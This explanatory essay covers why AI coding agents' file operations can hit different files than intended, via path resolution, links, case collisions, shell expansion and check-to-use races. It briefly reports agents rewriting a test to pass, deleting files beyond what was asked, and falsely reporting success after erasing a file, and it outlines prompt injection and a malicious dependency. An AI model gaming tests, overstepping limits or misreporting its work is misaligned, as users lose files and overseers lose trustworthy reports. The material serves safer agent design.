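# Why an AI agent's action can differ from what the agent believes it does, and how to close the gap

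## What happens between an agent's request and its effect?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. A tool might read a file, search the web or run a program. Most agents that work on a user's computer are coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini among the products that have reached millions of users. These agents act with their users' permissions and may perform hundreds of file operations and commands in one session.

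At each step the agent writes text that names something, such as a file, folder or program, and the computer acts on whatever that name refers to. This is usually what the agent meant. When it is not, the agent changes or deletes one thing while its own account describes another, and it may keep working from that false account.

When we say an agent "believes" something about a file, we mean that the text the model works from, or the text it writes, describes the file that way. The argument does not depend on whether models have beliefs in a richer sense.

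### The model, the harness and the tools

A language model cannot access a disk directly, so a program around it, called the harness, does so on its behalf. The harness sends the model a prompt with the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a few facts about the machine. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "write this text to this path". The harness executes any tool call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Bash tool* states that "Claude doesn't run commands itself". GitHub likewise describes the program that runs its Copilot agent's tools as "purely mechanical", while the model decides whether to continue.

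The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, gives "I added the architecture.md you asked for" as a typical last message. The model generates this message as it does its other text, and no step in the loop that Bolin describes checks it against the files on disk.

Models also keep no memory between calls. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the harness therefore has to replay the whole conversation each time. The model's only information about the disk is a transcript of earlier results. A folder listing from forty calls ago stays the same in that transcript even if the folder has since changed. When the transcript grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent it, so a late step may rely on a condensed version of an old observation.

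Harnesses give agents two ways to access the disk. Built-in file tools are part of the harness, so it can check each path before acting. The shell tool passes a line of text to a shell, a program that interprets commands and starts other programs, which run outside the harness. Zhong and colleagues point out that rules on the built-in tools do not apply to shell commands. Agents still need the shell because the built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compare, only Cursor lists a built-in tool named for deletion, so a request to delete a folder will usually go through the shell.

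### Files, paths and the working directory

On Unix systems, a file's name is stored separately from the file. The textbook chapter *Interlude* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2021) describes a file as an array of bytes that the system identifies by a number. A directory (folder) is a list that pairs readable names with these numbers. Somebody can remove an entry from the list, make a name refer to a different file, or add a second name for a file that already has one, all without changing the file's bytes.

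A path is a series of names. The kernel, the core of the operating system, finds the file that a path refers to. Programs make requests of the kernel through system calls, which the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* defines as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". The manual's *path_resolution(7)* describes how the kernel resolves a path. If the path begins with a slash, the kernel starts from the root, the top of the directory tree. Otherwise it starts from the working directory, which every running program inherits from the program that started it. The kernel then looks up each name in turn. If a name is a symbolic link, a small file that holds another path, the kernel normally follows that path before continuing. It follows at most 40 links in total.

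A path without a leading slash therefore identifies a file only in combination with the working directory. The agent learns that directory from text. Codex, for example, states it in a message at the start and adds a new message if it changes. Whether the agent's own change of directory lasts depends on the harness. *Bash tool*, Anthropic's guidance for developers, recommends keeping one shell process alive between calls, so the change lasts until a restart. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, starts a separate process for each command. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, a change of directory carries over there only if the new directory is inside the project or a directory that the user has added. Otherwise, the harness returns to the project directory and appends a notice to the result. If an agent leaves the project in one command and deletes something by relative path in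 the next, the deletion can therefore happen in different folders under the two designs.

### One request, from wish to report

Suppose Ana keeps a project in /home/ana/shop. It contains a folder called old-logs, which holds three log files from last year. She types "delete the old-logs folder".

The harness puts her sentence into the prompt along with the working directory. The model may first request a listing, which shows old-logs. It then calls the shell tool with a command made up of the name of the system's delete program, an option to remove a directory and its contents, and the word old-logs. In Codex, the call also has fields for a working directory and a time limit.

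Next the harness applies its rules. If they require Ana's approval, it shows her the command's text. If she refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. If she approves, the harness sends the command to the shell.

The shell processes the text before running the program. GNU's *Shell Operation*, from the manual for the widely used shell Bash, lists the stages. The shell breaks the line into words, parses the words into commands, and performs expansions, which replace certain characters with something else. For example, it replaces a wildcard with the names of all matching files. It then runs the program and waits for its exit status, a number the program returns when it finishes. Ana's command has nothing to expand, so the delete program receives old-logs as written.

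The delete program turns one request into four removals. The system call that deletes a directory fails unless the directory is empty, a rule that Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau explain by the amount of data a single command could otherwise destroy. The program therefore removes the three files one at a time and then the directory. For each removal, the kernel resolves a name and takes the entry out of its parent directory. The call that removes a file accepts only a name, so the caller can't specify which file it expects to find there. The call also removes only the name, so if one of the logs has a second name in another directory, its data stay on the disk.

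In the last step, the model reports what it did. GNU's manual for the delete program gives zero as the exit status for success, and the program prints the names of what it removes only if an option tells it to. So the model probably receives an empty output and a sign that nothing failed. It writes that it has deleted the old-logs folder, which is true in this case, but it took the folder's name from its own request. The result contained no full path or list of files. If the four removals had happened in a different folder named old-logs, the harness would have returned the same result.

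### Five places where belief and effect can part

The agent can pick the wrong name. Ana's project has both old-logs and logs-old, and the agent deletes the one she meant to keep. In a real case from the collection of public reports by Zhong and colleagues, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde, but the shell read the tilde as short for the user's home directory and deleted that directory. The agent had assumed that the shell would treat the tilde as a plain name, and the fix is to mark it as one. A mistake about the working directory can also make a name refer to the wrong file. Anthropic has built notices into Claude Code to help prevent this. For example, when a slow command moves to the background, the result includes a notice that any change of directory inside that command does not apply to later ones.

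An agent can also use the correct name and still affect the wrong files. If it asks to delete every file inside old-logs, but old-logs is a symbolic link to the folder with this year's logs, the request deletes this year's logs. Some system calls act on the link itself and others on what it points to, so an agent may also remove only a link to the old logs and report them deleted while they still take up disk space.

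Files can also change between the agent's check and its action. The agent lists old-logs and sees only last year's files, but a backup job moves this week's logs into the folder before the deletion runs. At least one model reply comes between the listing and the deletion, and sometimes a wait for Ana's approval does too. Claude Code's edit tool partly protects against this by requiring the call to quote the passage to be replaced. If the file has changed since the agent read it, the edit goes through only if that passage still matches the current content exactly and unambiguously, and the result then notes that the file has other changes. A deletion by name includes no such description of what the agent saw.

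A command can have effects that don't appear in its text. When the agent runs the clean-logs script in Ana's project, the script deletes a settings file along with the logs. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an ordinary build command in a project with a malicious dependency, which is outside code that the project relies on. During the build, the dependency reads the user's private login key and alters the shell's configuration. The approval prompt shows a harmless-looking build command, and afterwards neither the user nor the agent knows what happened. Someone who knew the shell's rules could have foreseen the accident with the tilde by reading the command, but reading the build command would not have helped, because the behaviour is in files that the command doesn't name.

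Finally, the report can be wrong, or the agent can misread it. For example, one protected file stops the deletion halfway, but the agent tells Ana that the folder is gone. Until version 2.1.208, Claude Code's harness reported "No files found" when the underlying search program rejected a search pattern, even if the text existed. An agent checking whether anything still used old-logs would have concluded that nothing did. The tool now returns an error with the search program's explanation. Exit statuses can cause similar errors, because a status of 1 means "no match" from one program and a failure from another. Claude Code treats 1 as a normal result for certain listed commands, but the list omits a common program for comparing files, so when two files differ, the model is told that the command failed. The agent's own account can also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues cite an agent that announced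 "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

One accident can involve several of these. For example, an agent may delete files through a link, receive an accurate "success" message, and then misinform its user as a result. It is hard to say how common each one is, because Zhong and colleagues sort their reports by whether the model, the harness or the user failed, not by where the effect diverged from what the agent believed.

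### Attackers, and agents with the wrong goal

A colleague may have created the link at old-logs to save disk space, or an attacker may have created it in the hope that an agent would delete through it. The kernel follows it either way. In both cases, the name doesn't lead to the folder it seems to name, and a deletion that refuses to follow links is safe. An attacker makes a harmful mismatch more likely, because they can place the link deliberately rather than relying on chance, choose the most damaging target and try again after a failure. A measure that makes mismatches rare may therefore be good enough against accidents but close to useless against an attacker. The problem matters even when everyone with access to the machine is trusted, because backup jobs, build scripts and other agents also move files around, and a mismatch can affect anything the user has permission to change.

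A separate problem arises when an agent requests the wrong action and the tool carries it out correctly. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that deleted files when the user had asked for an archive, and agents that rewrote a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program. In those cases the effect matched the agent's request, so even a flawless tool interface would have deleted the files.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the agent would still have acted if it had first seen an exact list of the effects. If so, the goal was wrong; otherwise, the fault lay somewhere between the request and the effect. The agent with the tilde would presumably have stopped. The test is hard to apply in some cases. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code, and it is hard to tell from outside whether it disregarded the limit or had a false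 record of which files were its own.

The same distinction applies to attacks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent then requests what the attacker wants. The malicious dependency works through a command that the agent had good reason to run, and leaves the agent's goal unchanged. Better tools for matching effects to requests would help directly against the malicious dependency. They would help less against prompt injection, but they would at least make the log of the agent's requests a reliable record of what it did.

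## How can a path lead to a file other than the one it seems to name?

The operating system resolves a path such as /home/ana/shop/notes.txt by looking up each name in turn, and each result depends on what the disk holds at that moment. A reader would expect a file called notes.txt inside a folder called shop, but either name could be a link to somewhere else, and the path would look the same. The shell may also change the path before the kernel receives it.

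### How the kernel resolves a path

On Linux the steps are as follows, according to the Linux manual:

1. The kernel starts at the root if the path begins with a slash. Otherwise it starts at the working directory, or at an open directory that the program supplies.
2. The kernel looks up each name in turn. If a name before the last is missing or belongs to an ordinary file, the request fails.
3. If a name is a symbolic link, the kernel follows it before continuing. A relative path stored in the link starts from the directory that holds the link.
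4. Two dots (..) mean the parent of the directory that the kernel has reached. At the root they lead back to the root.
5. If someone has mounted another file system on a directory, so that the contents of a disk or network share appear there, the kernel continues at the top of that file system.
6. The last name may belong to a file or a directory, and it need not exist, because the program may be about to create it. Whether the kernel follows a link here depends on the system call.

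Much of the trouble comes from the last name in a path. According to the Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)*, nearly every system call follows links that come earlier in a path. Most also follow a link in the last position, but the calls that remove or rename a file act on the link itself. A trailing slash changes this because it makes the kernel treat the name before it as a directory to enter, so the paths "shared" and "shared/" can refer to different things.

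### A worked example with two dots

Suppose Ana's project contains a symbolic link called shared, which points to /srv/data, a folder her whole team uses. An agent working in /home/ana/shop asks to read shared/../notes.txt. The path appears to go into shared and straight back out, so it seems to name the project's own notes.txt.

To open shared/../notes.txt, the kernel starts in /home/ana/shop, finds that shared is a link to /srv/data and moves there. The two dots then take it to the parent directory, /srv, so it opens /srv/notes.txt.

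A program that tidies the text first gets the other answer. Tidying removes repeated slashes, single dots, and each name followed by two dots, along with those two dots, which leaves just notes.txt. Python's normpath function works this way, and the Python documentation's *os.path* page warns that this may change the meaning of a path that contains symbolic links. Programmers can easily call normpath without knowing it, because abspath, the function for making a path absolute, normally uses it. If a harness shows the user the output of abspath but passes the original text to the kernel, the user approves a read of /home/ana/shop/notes.txt and the agent receives /srv/notes.txt. Python's realpath function follows the links instead and returns /srv/notes.txt, which is the resolved path, the one that remains after following every link and relative step.

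A user reported normpath's behaviour as a fault on the Python bug tracker, arguing that it is safe to remove extra slashes and single dots but not a name followed by two dots. The function still removes both the name and the two dots. A participant in the forum thread *What is the use case for `os.path.normpath()`?* noted that pathlib, Python's newer path library, offers only the version of this operation that follows links.

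On Windows, tidying the text of a path correctly predicts which file it opens. Windows normalizes almost every path before looking anything up, and Microsoft's *File path formats on Windows systems* lists removing two dots and the name before them as one of the steps. The same request on Windows therefore opens the project's notes.txt. Windows doesn't check that the removed name exists. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), an article on the Go programming language, gives the example of a/../b, which opens b on Windows even when there is no a. If developers test a harness on only one of the two systems, it can name the wrong file on the other.

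Bash and the kernel can interpret ".." differently. If the agent tells Bash to change into shared and then to "..", it ends up back in /home/ana/shop, because Bash by default keeps its own record of the working directory as text. If the agent stays in shared and asks a program to list "..", the program lists /srv, because the kernel resolves the path. *Lexical File Names in Plan 9 or Getting Dot-Dot Right* (Pike, 2000) describes the same difference between the Korn shell and the Unix kernel and calls it "a symptom of a diseased system, not a healthy shell".

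Pike's own remedy was for Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Laboratories. Its kernel records the absolute path by which a program reached each open file, and resolves `..` by removing the last component of that path. `..` then leads to the directory a reader of the path would expect, unless someone renames a directory along it.

### Symbolic links and hard links

A symbolic link stores a path, so it can point to a directory, to another disk or to something that no longer exists. If someone deletes the target and creates a new file at the same path, the link leads to the new file. If someone moves a link that stores a relative path, the link may stop working or lead to a different file, because the kernel resolves the path from the link's new directory.

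Suppose that notes.txt in Ana's project is a symbolic link to the team's file, /srv/notes.txt, and the agent asks to write new text to notes.txt. A reader would expect this to change one file in the project. If the tool opens the path and writes, the kernel follows the link and changes /srv/notes.txt. Other tools write the new text to a temporary file and then rename that file to notes.txt. Renaming does not follow a link at the end of the destination path, so the new file replaces the link, and /srv/notes.txt keeps its old text. The request and the success message are the same in both cases.

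A hard link is harder to notice than a symbolic link because it is a second name for the same file, with no stored target path for a program to read. Suppose an agent makes a hard link to notes.txt called notes-backup.txt and treats it as a copy. If a tool then edits notes.txt in place, the "backup" changes too. If the tool instead saves by writing a new file and renaming it to notes.txt, the old text remains under notes-backup.txt.

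Hard links can't refer to directories or cross file systems, which limits the damage somewhat. On Windows, they can also make a directory listing wrong. According to Microsoft's *Hard links and junctions*, a change to a file's size or attributes shows up only in the directory entry for the name used to make the change. If someone clears the read-only attribute through one name, a listing of another name still shows the file as read-only, and an agent relying on that listing would think the file was protected.

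### Junctions and mounts

A junction is a Windows directory entry that redirects to another directory, possibly on a different local drive. A path through a junction looks like a path through an ordinary folder, and both people and programs have mistaken one for the other. Fauske reported in *shutil.rmtree fails when target has an internal directory junction (Windows)* that Python's test for links returned false for junctions, while its test for directories returned true. Users can run into this without creating a junction themselves, because tools such as lerna, the JavaScript package manager that created Fauske's, make them in normal use.

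Python now has a separate test for junctions, but treating them as symbolic links everywhere would also be wrong. A made-up example on the Python bug tracker has a junction from `C:\work\foo\bar` to `C:\work\bar`. The target folder contains a symbolic link to `..\remote`. A program that follows the junction and then the link reaches `C:\work\foo\remote`, because Windows resolves the `..` against the path the program used. If the program first replaced the junction with its target, it would look for `C:\work\remote` instead.

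Mounts hide files as well as redirecting paths. Once someone mounts a disk on /home/ana/shop/exports, that path leads to the disk, and the folder's earlier contents can't be reached through it until someone unmounts the disk. An agent that saved a report there before the mount will find it missing, although nobody deleted it.

A bind mount makes an existing directory appear in a second place on the same machine. The kernel has no link to follow, so the resolved path still shows the apparent location. Python's function for detecting mounts can't reliably find bind mounts within one file system, according to its documentation. The Go feature that Neil describes keeps file operations inside a chosen directory but does not block bind mounts, on the grounds that only an administrator can create them.

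Linux can also give a process its own root directory and its own set of mounts. Containers use this to give programs a separate view of the machine. If a harness runs outside a container and its shell tool runs inside, both can resolve /work/notes.txt correctly yet open different files. A check by the harness then provides no evidence about the file the command will change.

### Letter case, Unicode and trimmed names

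Linux file systems normally treat Notes.txt and notes.txt as two files. Windows, and macOS in its usual configuration, treat them as one but keep the capitalization used when the file was created. Suppose an agent on such a Mac writes to Notes.txt in a folder that already contains notes.txt. The agent expects a second file, but the system opens the existing one, and the folder listing still shows only notes.txt. Knowing the operating system isn't always enough to tell which rule applies, because Linux's ext4 file system has been able to ignore case in individual directories since 2019. A single path can therefore pass through directories with different rules.

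Distinct files can also end up with the same name when they move between the two kinds of system. Basu, Sampson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Unsafe at Any Copy*. They generated pairs of files, directories, links and other objects whose names differed only in case, then used common tools to copy them from a case-sensitive directory to a case-insensitive one. They logged system calls to find any file that a tool had created under one name and then used under another.

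The tools handled name collisions differently. The archive program tar deleted the first file and created the second without warning. The synchronization program rsync silently overwrote the first file's contents but kept its name, so a file called foo could hold the text of FOO. zip prompted the user to choose what to do. The ordinary copy command, cp, reported an error when it was given the whole folder, but silently overwrote files when the shell had expanded a wildcard into a list of the folder's contents. When two directories collided, several tools merged them, and the result could take on the second directory's looser permissions. In one test with hard links, a collision between zzz and ZZZ replaced the contents of a third file, hfoo, whose name did not collide with any other.

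Basu and colleagues count only two of these responses as preventing unsafe effects: refusing the copy and renaming one of the files. Asking the user works only if the user gives the right answer. Colliding names also occur in real software. In 74,688 packages for the Debian version of Linux, Basu and colleagues found 12,237 file names that would collide on a case-insensitive system.

A harmless example appears in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2023), a record of discussions among users of the Lean proof assistant. One contributor had added test/Change.lean to a project that already contained test/change.lean. On another user's machine, the version control program Git warned that the two files had collided and kept only one. It then refused to switch branches, with a message that "local changes" would be lost. Presumably it had treated the remaining file as an edited version of the missing one.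 An agent that believed this message would look for an edit that nobody had made.

Attackers have also exploited the assumption that different names refer to different files. Git had a vulnerability, patched in 2021, in which it treated two names in a repository as separate although the user's file system treated them as one. Because one of the names was a link, downloading a malicious repository could place a script where Git would run it. A later thesis, *Your Name is My Name*, found that such name collisions could bring back symbolic link attacks even in programs designed to prevent those attacks.

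There is no universal rule for which letters match when a file system ignores case. The essay *case insensitive file systems* (2019) gives the example of Turkish, where a standard rule that works for most languages fails. Systems disagree about other characters too. Windows and Apple file systems treat temp_200K, written with the Unicode kelvin character, as the same name as temp_200k, but ZFS treats the two as different even when it ignores case. The usual folding rules turn floß, FLOSS and floss into one name.

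Unicode can also store the same visible character in more than one way. The letter é may be a single code or an e followed by a separate accent. A typical Linux file system treats these as two different names, even though they look identical on screen. If the agent reads a name in one form and writes it in the other, it may get a "not found" error or create a second file beside the first.

Windows also removes periods and spaces from the end of most paths during normalization, so "report." opens report. Both files can exist because programs can skip normalization by using a special prefix. Microsoft's *Path Normalization* shows foo and "foo." in the same folder. An agent that copies "foo." from such a listing reaches foo instead. A path such as D:logs, with no slash after the colon, starts from the last directory used on drive D, not from the top of the drive.

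### What the shell changes first

All the steps so far begin with the path the kernel receives. When an agent uses the shell tool, that path may differ from the one the agent wrote.

Python's file functions, unlike the shell, do not expand a tilde to the home directory unless the program asks for it. Suppose an agent saves something under ~/drafts with a built-in file tool that takes the path literally and creates any missing folders. The tool creates a folder named ~ inside the project. If the agent later tries to delete that folder through the shell without quoting its name, the shell expands the tilde and the command targets the user's home directory instead. The tilde accident that Zhong and colleagues collected could have happened this way, though the publicly reported case may have begun differently.

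An unset variable can also change where a path leads. By default, Bash replaces it with nothing, so `$DIR/logs` becomes `/logs`, at the root of the filesystem. Python's `os.path.expandvars` leaves an unknown variable in the path as written, which will probably cause an error. Harness designers could turn on Bash's `set -u` option, which makes it stop at an unset variable.

The shell expands a wildcard only when it runs the command, so the wildcard may match different files from those the agent saw in an earlier listing. In Bash, a plain star also skips names that begin with a dot, so a command to delete everything in a folder can leave settings files behind. The shell also splits unquoted names at spaces. If Ana has one folder called "old logs" and another called "logs", an unquoted command to delete old logs passes the delete program two names, "old" and "logs", and can delete the wrong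 folder. Quotation marks keep the name together, but they also stop the shell from expanding a tilde or a star, so quoting everything doesn't solve the problem. A tool that takes a list of exact file names and starts the program without a shell avoids these problems.

The table below lists the main cases. Relative paths start from /home/ana/shop unless the entry gives a Windows path.

| Text | What a reader would expect | What the system uses |
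|---|---|---|
| notes.txt, a symbolic link | A file in the project | The file that the link names, for reading or writing in place |
| shared/report.txt | A file in a project folder | /srv/data/report.txt |
| shared/../notes.txt | The project's notes.txt | /srv/notes.txt on Linux, the project's notes.txt on Windows |
| notes-backup.txt, a hard link | A separate copy | The same file as notes.txt |
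| C:\shop\lib\a.txt, where lib is a junction | A file inside shop | A file in another folder, perhaps on another drive |
| exports/report.txt, after a mount on exports | The report saved there earlier | The mounted disk's report.txt, if it has one |
| Notes.txt, beside notes.txt | A second file | notes.txt, if the directory ignores case |
| é in a file name | One possible name | One of two names that look the same, on typical Linux file systems |
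| ~ in a shell command | A file called ~ | The user's home directory |
| * in a shell command | Everything in the folder | Names that match now, normally without those starting with a dot |
| old logs, unquoted in a shell command | One folder | Two names, old and logs |

### Deleting a link and deleting what lies behind it

When the agent deletes the link `shared`, `/srv/data` is untouched, because a deletion removes only a name. According to the Linux man-pages, removing a link with `rm`, the standard delete command, never affects the file behind it.

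If the request is instead to delete everything in shared, the shell expands the wildcard into names such as shared/january.csv and shared/february.csv. The link is no longer the last part of each path, so the kernel follows it and removes the files from /srv/data. Of the two requests, only this one destroys the team's data, though it sounds milder to someone who thinks shared is a folder.

Programs that work through a whole tree of folders need a rule for handling links. By convention, Unix commands don't enter linked directories by default, but many have options to follow links given on the command line or all links they encounter. The same command can treat links differently when it runs recursively. For example, chown changes the owner of a link's target when run on that link alone, but by default it doesn't change the target's owner when run recursively.

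Python's tools follow different conventions, according to the *shutil* page of its documentation. By default, the function for copying a tree copies what the links point to, so a copy of Ana's project would contain its own duplicate of /srv/data. An agent could safely edit the files in that duplicate, but if the copy had preserved the links, the same edit would change the team's originals. Python's function for deleting a tree raises an error if the starting path is a symbolic link, whereas rm removes the link. If the destination of a move is a link to a directory, Python's move function puts the file inside that directory, so an agent that tried to rename draft to shared would put draft in /srv/data.

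These differences are partly deliberate. Someone making an archive to send to another machine probably wants the linked files included, but someone cleaning up a project almost certainly doesn't want them deleted. The worst result comes when a delete program mistakes a link for a folder. Before version 3.8, Python's function for deleting a directory tree on Windows emptied the directory behind a junction and then removed the junction. The fix was to make the function treat junctions like symbolic links, as eryksun (2021) explained on Python's bug tracker.

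### What a resolved path cannot show

A harness could compute the resolved path before each action, compare it with its rules and show it to the user. This would catch the detour through `shared` and most other symbolic links. It would work less well for files that don't exist yet. By default, Python's `realpath` resolves as much of the path as it can and appends the rest unchecked. Its strict mode reports an error instead, which is little help when an agent is creating a file. The Go library *filepath securejoin*, which computes paths within a given directory, also leaves missing parts as they are.

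A symbolic link whose target is missing can lead an agent to create a file in the wrong place. Python's test for whether a path exists returns false for such a link, so the agent may conclude that the name is free and write a new file there. An ordinary write follows the link and creates the file at the target, perhaps outside the project. Resolving the link first would show the agent the target's path.

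Resolving a path doesn't reveal hard links, because each of a file's names resolves to itself. A file can therefore pass a rule that allows changes only inside the project while also having a name outside it. Python's samefile function checks whether two paths lead to the same file by comparing the device and the number that identifies the file on it, but the program must already know both paths. Unix also records how many names a file has, so a harness could warn the user when there is more than one, though the count doesn't show where the others are.

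A harness that compares resolved paths as text can fail to recognize a file when the requested name differs only in letter case. Python's function for normalizing case converts paths to lower case on Windows but leaves them unchanged elsewhere, including on Macs. A rule that protects secrets.txt could then fail to match a request for Secrets.txt, even where both names open the same file. Basu and colleagues argue that extending realpath to detect collisions would not solve this, because ordinary programs cannot determine which case-folding rules a file system will apply. They instead propose a kernel option that programs could use to block opening a file whose stored name differs from the requested one.

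The resolved path is still only text. When a program opens it, the kernel looks up every name again, starting from the root. If someone has replaced one of the folders with a link since the harness computed the path, the kernel follows that link.

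## Why is it not enough to check a file before using it?

When a harness approves a resolved path and the kernel then looks it up again, something can change between the two lookups. This makes a check-to-use race possible, in which a program checks something about a file and then relies on the result even though something has changed since the check. Security researchers usually call this TOCTOU or TOCTTOU, for "time of check to time of use".

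### Two calls that take the same name

The classic case comes from Unix programs that run with more rights than the person who started them. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a printing program. It runs with the administrator's rights because it has to write to a queue that ordinary users can't write to, but those rights also let it read every file on the machine. When a user asks it to print a file, it must check that the user is allowed to read that file, because otherwise anyone could use it to print other people's private files.

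In 1979, Unix gained a system call for this check, access(), which takes a path and reports whether the user who started the program may use the file there. If so, the program calls open() with the same path.

| Moment | Printing program | Another process | File that letter.txt refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls access() on letter.txt and learns that Ben may read it | | Ben's letter |
| 2 | | Makes the name refer to a different file | The payroll, which Ben may not read |
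| 3 | Calls open() on letter.txt with its own rights and prints the contents | | The payroll |

Both calls work correctly. access() gives the correct answer for Ben's letter, and open() opens whichever file has the name when it runs. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004), to which Borisov and colleagues replied under the same main title, traces the problem to a limit of Unix. Each system call is atomic, which means that no other process can interrupt it or see it half done, but this isn't guaranteed for two calls in a row.

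Opening the file first and checking it afterwards doesn't help either. In 1994 a participant on the security mailing list Bugtraq called this the "obvious correct coding", with the program closing the file again if the check fails. In reply, der Mouse (1994) said that opening can already do damage, because the call may create a file where the user has no right to create one. The later check with access() also looks up the file by name, and by then somebody may have switched the name back to a different file. According to der Mouse, the only correct course was to carry out the operation under the identity of the user who needs the permission. The kernel then applies that user's rights while it opens the file, so the program needs no separate check.

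### Which pairs of calls are at risk

In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) worked out when two calls in a row can go wrong. Their analysis depends on the difference between a path and a file handle, which is a reference to an opened file (called a file descriptor in Unix). The kernel resolves a path again each time it is used, whereas a handle refers directly to the file and no other process can redirect it.

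Two calls can reach different files if both take a path, or if one takes a path and the other takes a handle that the program obtained separately. They reach the same file, whatever happens to its name, if both use the same handle or if the first call opens the path and the second uses the resulting handle.

A risky pair of calls does harm only if someone can change what the name refers to between the two calls. Bishop and Dilger call the risky pair the "programming condition" and the opportunity to interfere the "environmental condition", and a program is exploitable only when both hold. They prove that an untrusted user who can redirect any one directory along a path can redirect the whole path. If the path includes a symbolic link, this also applies to every directory in the link's stored path. When an agent in Ana's project opens shared/report.txt, the outcome therefore depends on who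 can change /srv and /srv/data as well as her own folders.

To see how common the fault was, Bishop and Dilger wrote a tool that searched source code for risky pairs and ran it on sendmail, a widely used mail program. The tool reported 24 pairs, and they kept five after reading the code. In the worst of these, sendmail read a file's permission settings by name, delivered the mail, and then restored the settings by name, assuming the name still referred to the same file. If it didn't, sendmail could make somebody's confidential file readable to others. The next version restored the settings through a handle, so it no longer relied on the name.

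The tool missed some cases by design because it compared only the text of the arguments. Bishop and Dilger also show that the general question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for all programs. Any tool must therefore miss some cases or raise false alarms.

### An old fault

The idea is older than access(). *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976), a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, already used the phrases "time-of-check to time-of-use" and "timing window". In its example, an operating system checks a memory address, rather than a file name, in a user's request and then puts the request in a queue. When the request's turn comes, the system reads the address again from memory that the user can still change. If the system had copied the address into its own memory before checking it,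 it would have used the address it checked. Dean and Hu cite an even earlier source, W. S. McPhee's 1974 article on an IBM operating system.

The same weakness appeared in Unix three years after the Bureau's report. Dean and Hu looked for the first published description of the race between access() and open() and found none from before 1993, though several Unix veterans remembered it as folklore from the late 1980s. Bishop's well-known 1987 guide to writing privileged programs doesn't mention it. In 1993 a public security advisory described the race in xterm, a terminal program that could save a session to a file of the user's choice. Bishop's *Race Conditions, Files, and Security Flaws* (1995) then treated such races as a class, a year before Bishop's paper with Dilger.

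### What Dean and Hu proved

By 2004 the usual advice was to avoid access() altogether, and the manuals for FreeBSD and Mac OS X said that nobody should ever use it. Many programmers still wondered whether some clever series of extra checks could make it safe. Most believed that none could, but Dean and Hu knew of no proof, or even of a precise statement of the claim. They supplied both. Their theorem has three premises:

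1. The program can find out whether the user has access only by working from the path, either with access() or by examining the directories itself.
2. No call that checks access also returns a handle, or any other fixed identifier of the file, in the same atomic step.
3. The attacker can win every race against the program.

If all three hold, no sequence of calls makes the program secure. To prove this, Dean and Hu write any attempted solution as a string of *a*'s and *o*'s, where *a* is a call that checks access and *o* is any other call. An attacker who wins every race can make the name refer to a permitted file during each *a* and to one particular forbidden file during each *o*. Every check then succeeds, and because all the other calls deal with the same forbidden file, the program never receives contradictory answers. Adding more checks only adds more *a*'s to the string. Dean and Hu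 extend the argument to anything that a program cannot check and acquire in one atomic step.

The premise about paths holds even though a program can look up the permissions of a file it has already opened. Those permissions cover only the file. Whether Ben may read it also depends on every directory along the path, and the handle doesn't record the path.

In Dean and Hu's summary of the theorem, no portable, deterministic solution exists without changes to the system call interface. The portability requirement excludes two methods that can work. A program can temporarily take on the user's identity, as der Mouse recommended, but the calls for doing so behave differently across Unix systems and sometimes fail without an error. A program can also start a second process that permanently gives up its extra rights, opens the file and passes the handle back. Dean and Hu think this is somewhat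 better and object mainly that starting a process is slow. A programmer who writes for a single system and can accept that delay can therefore solve the problem despite the theorem.

Because the claim refers to the interface, a change to the kernel could still fix the problem. Dean and Hu suggest an option that makes open() apply the user's rights instead of the program's, so that checking and opening become one step. A "deterministic" solution has to work whatever the timing. They gave up this requirement, along with the premise that the attacker always wins.

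### A defence that relied on luck

Their defence makes the attacker win many races in a row. The program calls access() and open() as usual, then repeats the pair *k* more times. After each repeat it compares the newly opened file with the one it opened at the start, using the number by which the system identifies each file. To get through, an attacker must have the permitted file in place for every check and the same forbidden file in place for every opening. That takes at least 2*k* + 1 well-timed changes. If *p* is the chance of winning one race, the chance of winning them all is roughly

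p²ᵏ⁺¹

The program's work grows in proportion to *k*, while the attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially. Dean and Hu compare this to adding bits to an encryption key. They suggest seven extra rounds, which makes 15 races. If the attacker wins one race in ten, the chance of winning all 15 is 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. The method works only when a program can open the file repeatedly without side effects. This rules out calls that must create a new file and some devices, such as a tape drive that rewinds when opened.

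The formula assumes that the races are independent and that the attacker has the same chance *p* of winning each one. Dean and Hu call this "obviously not realistic" but argue that it matters little. If the chances differ, or winning one race affects the next, the result is still a product of 2*k* + 1 probabilities, and it stays small as long as they do. They were more concerned about an attacker who stays exactly in step with the program, which would bring *p* close to 1. They recommended random delays before each call to counter this.

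They also measured how hard the races were. On computers with one processor, attacks on the plain pair of calls succeeded 14 times in a million attempts under FreeBSD and once in 1.5 million under Linux. On a Sun workstation from the early 1990s the figure was 1,316 in a million. Dean and Hu's explanation is that a processor still gives each process a turn of some tens of milliseconds, as it did decades ago, and a faster processor more often gets through both calls within one turn. A second processor removes this protection, because the other process no longer has to wait. On a machine with two processors the attack succeeded 117,573 times in a million. (At that rate the formula gives about 10⁻¹⁴ for seven rounds, slightly worse than the advertised figure but still tiny.)

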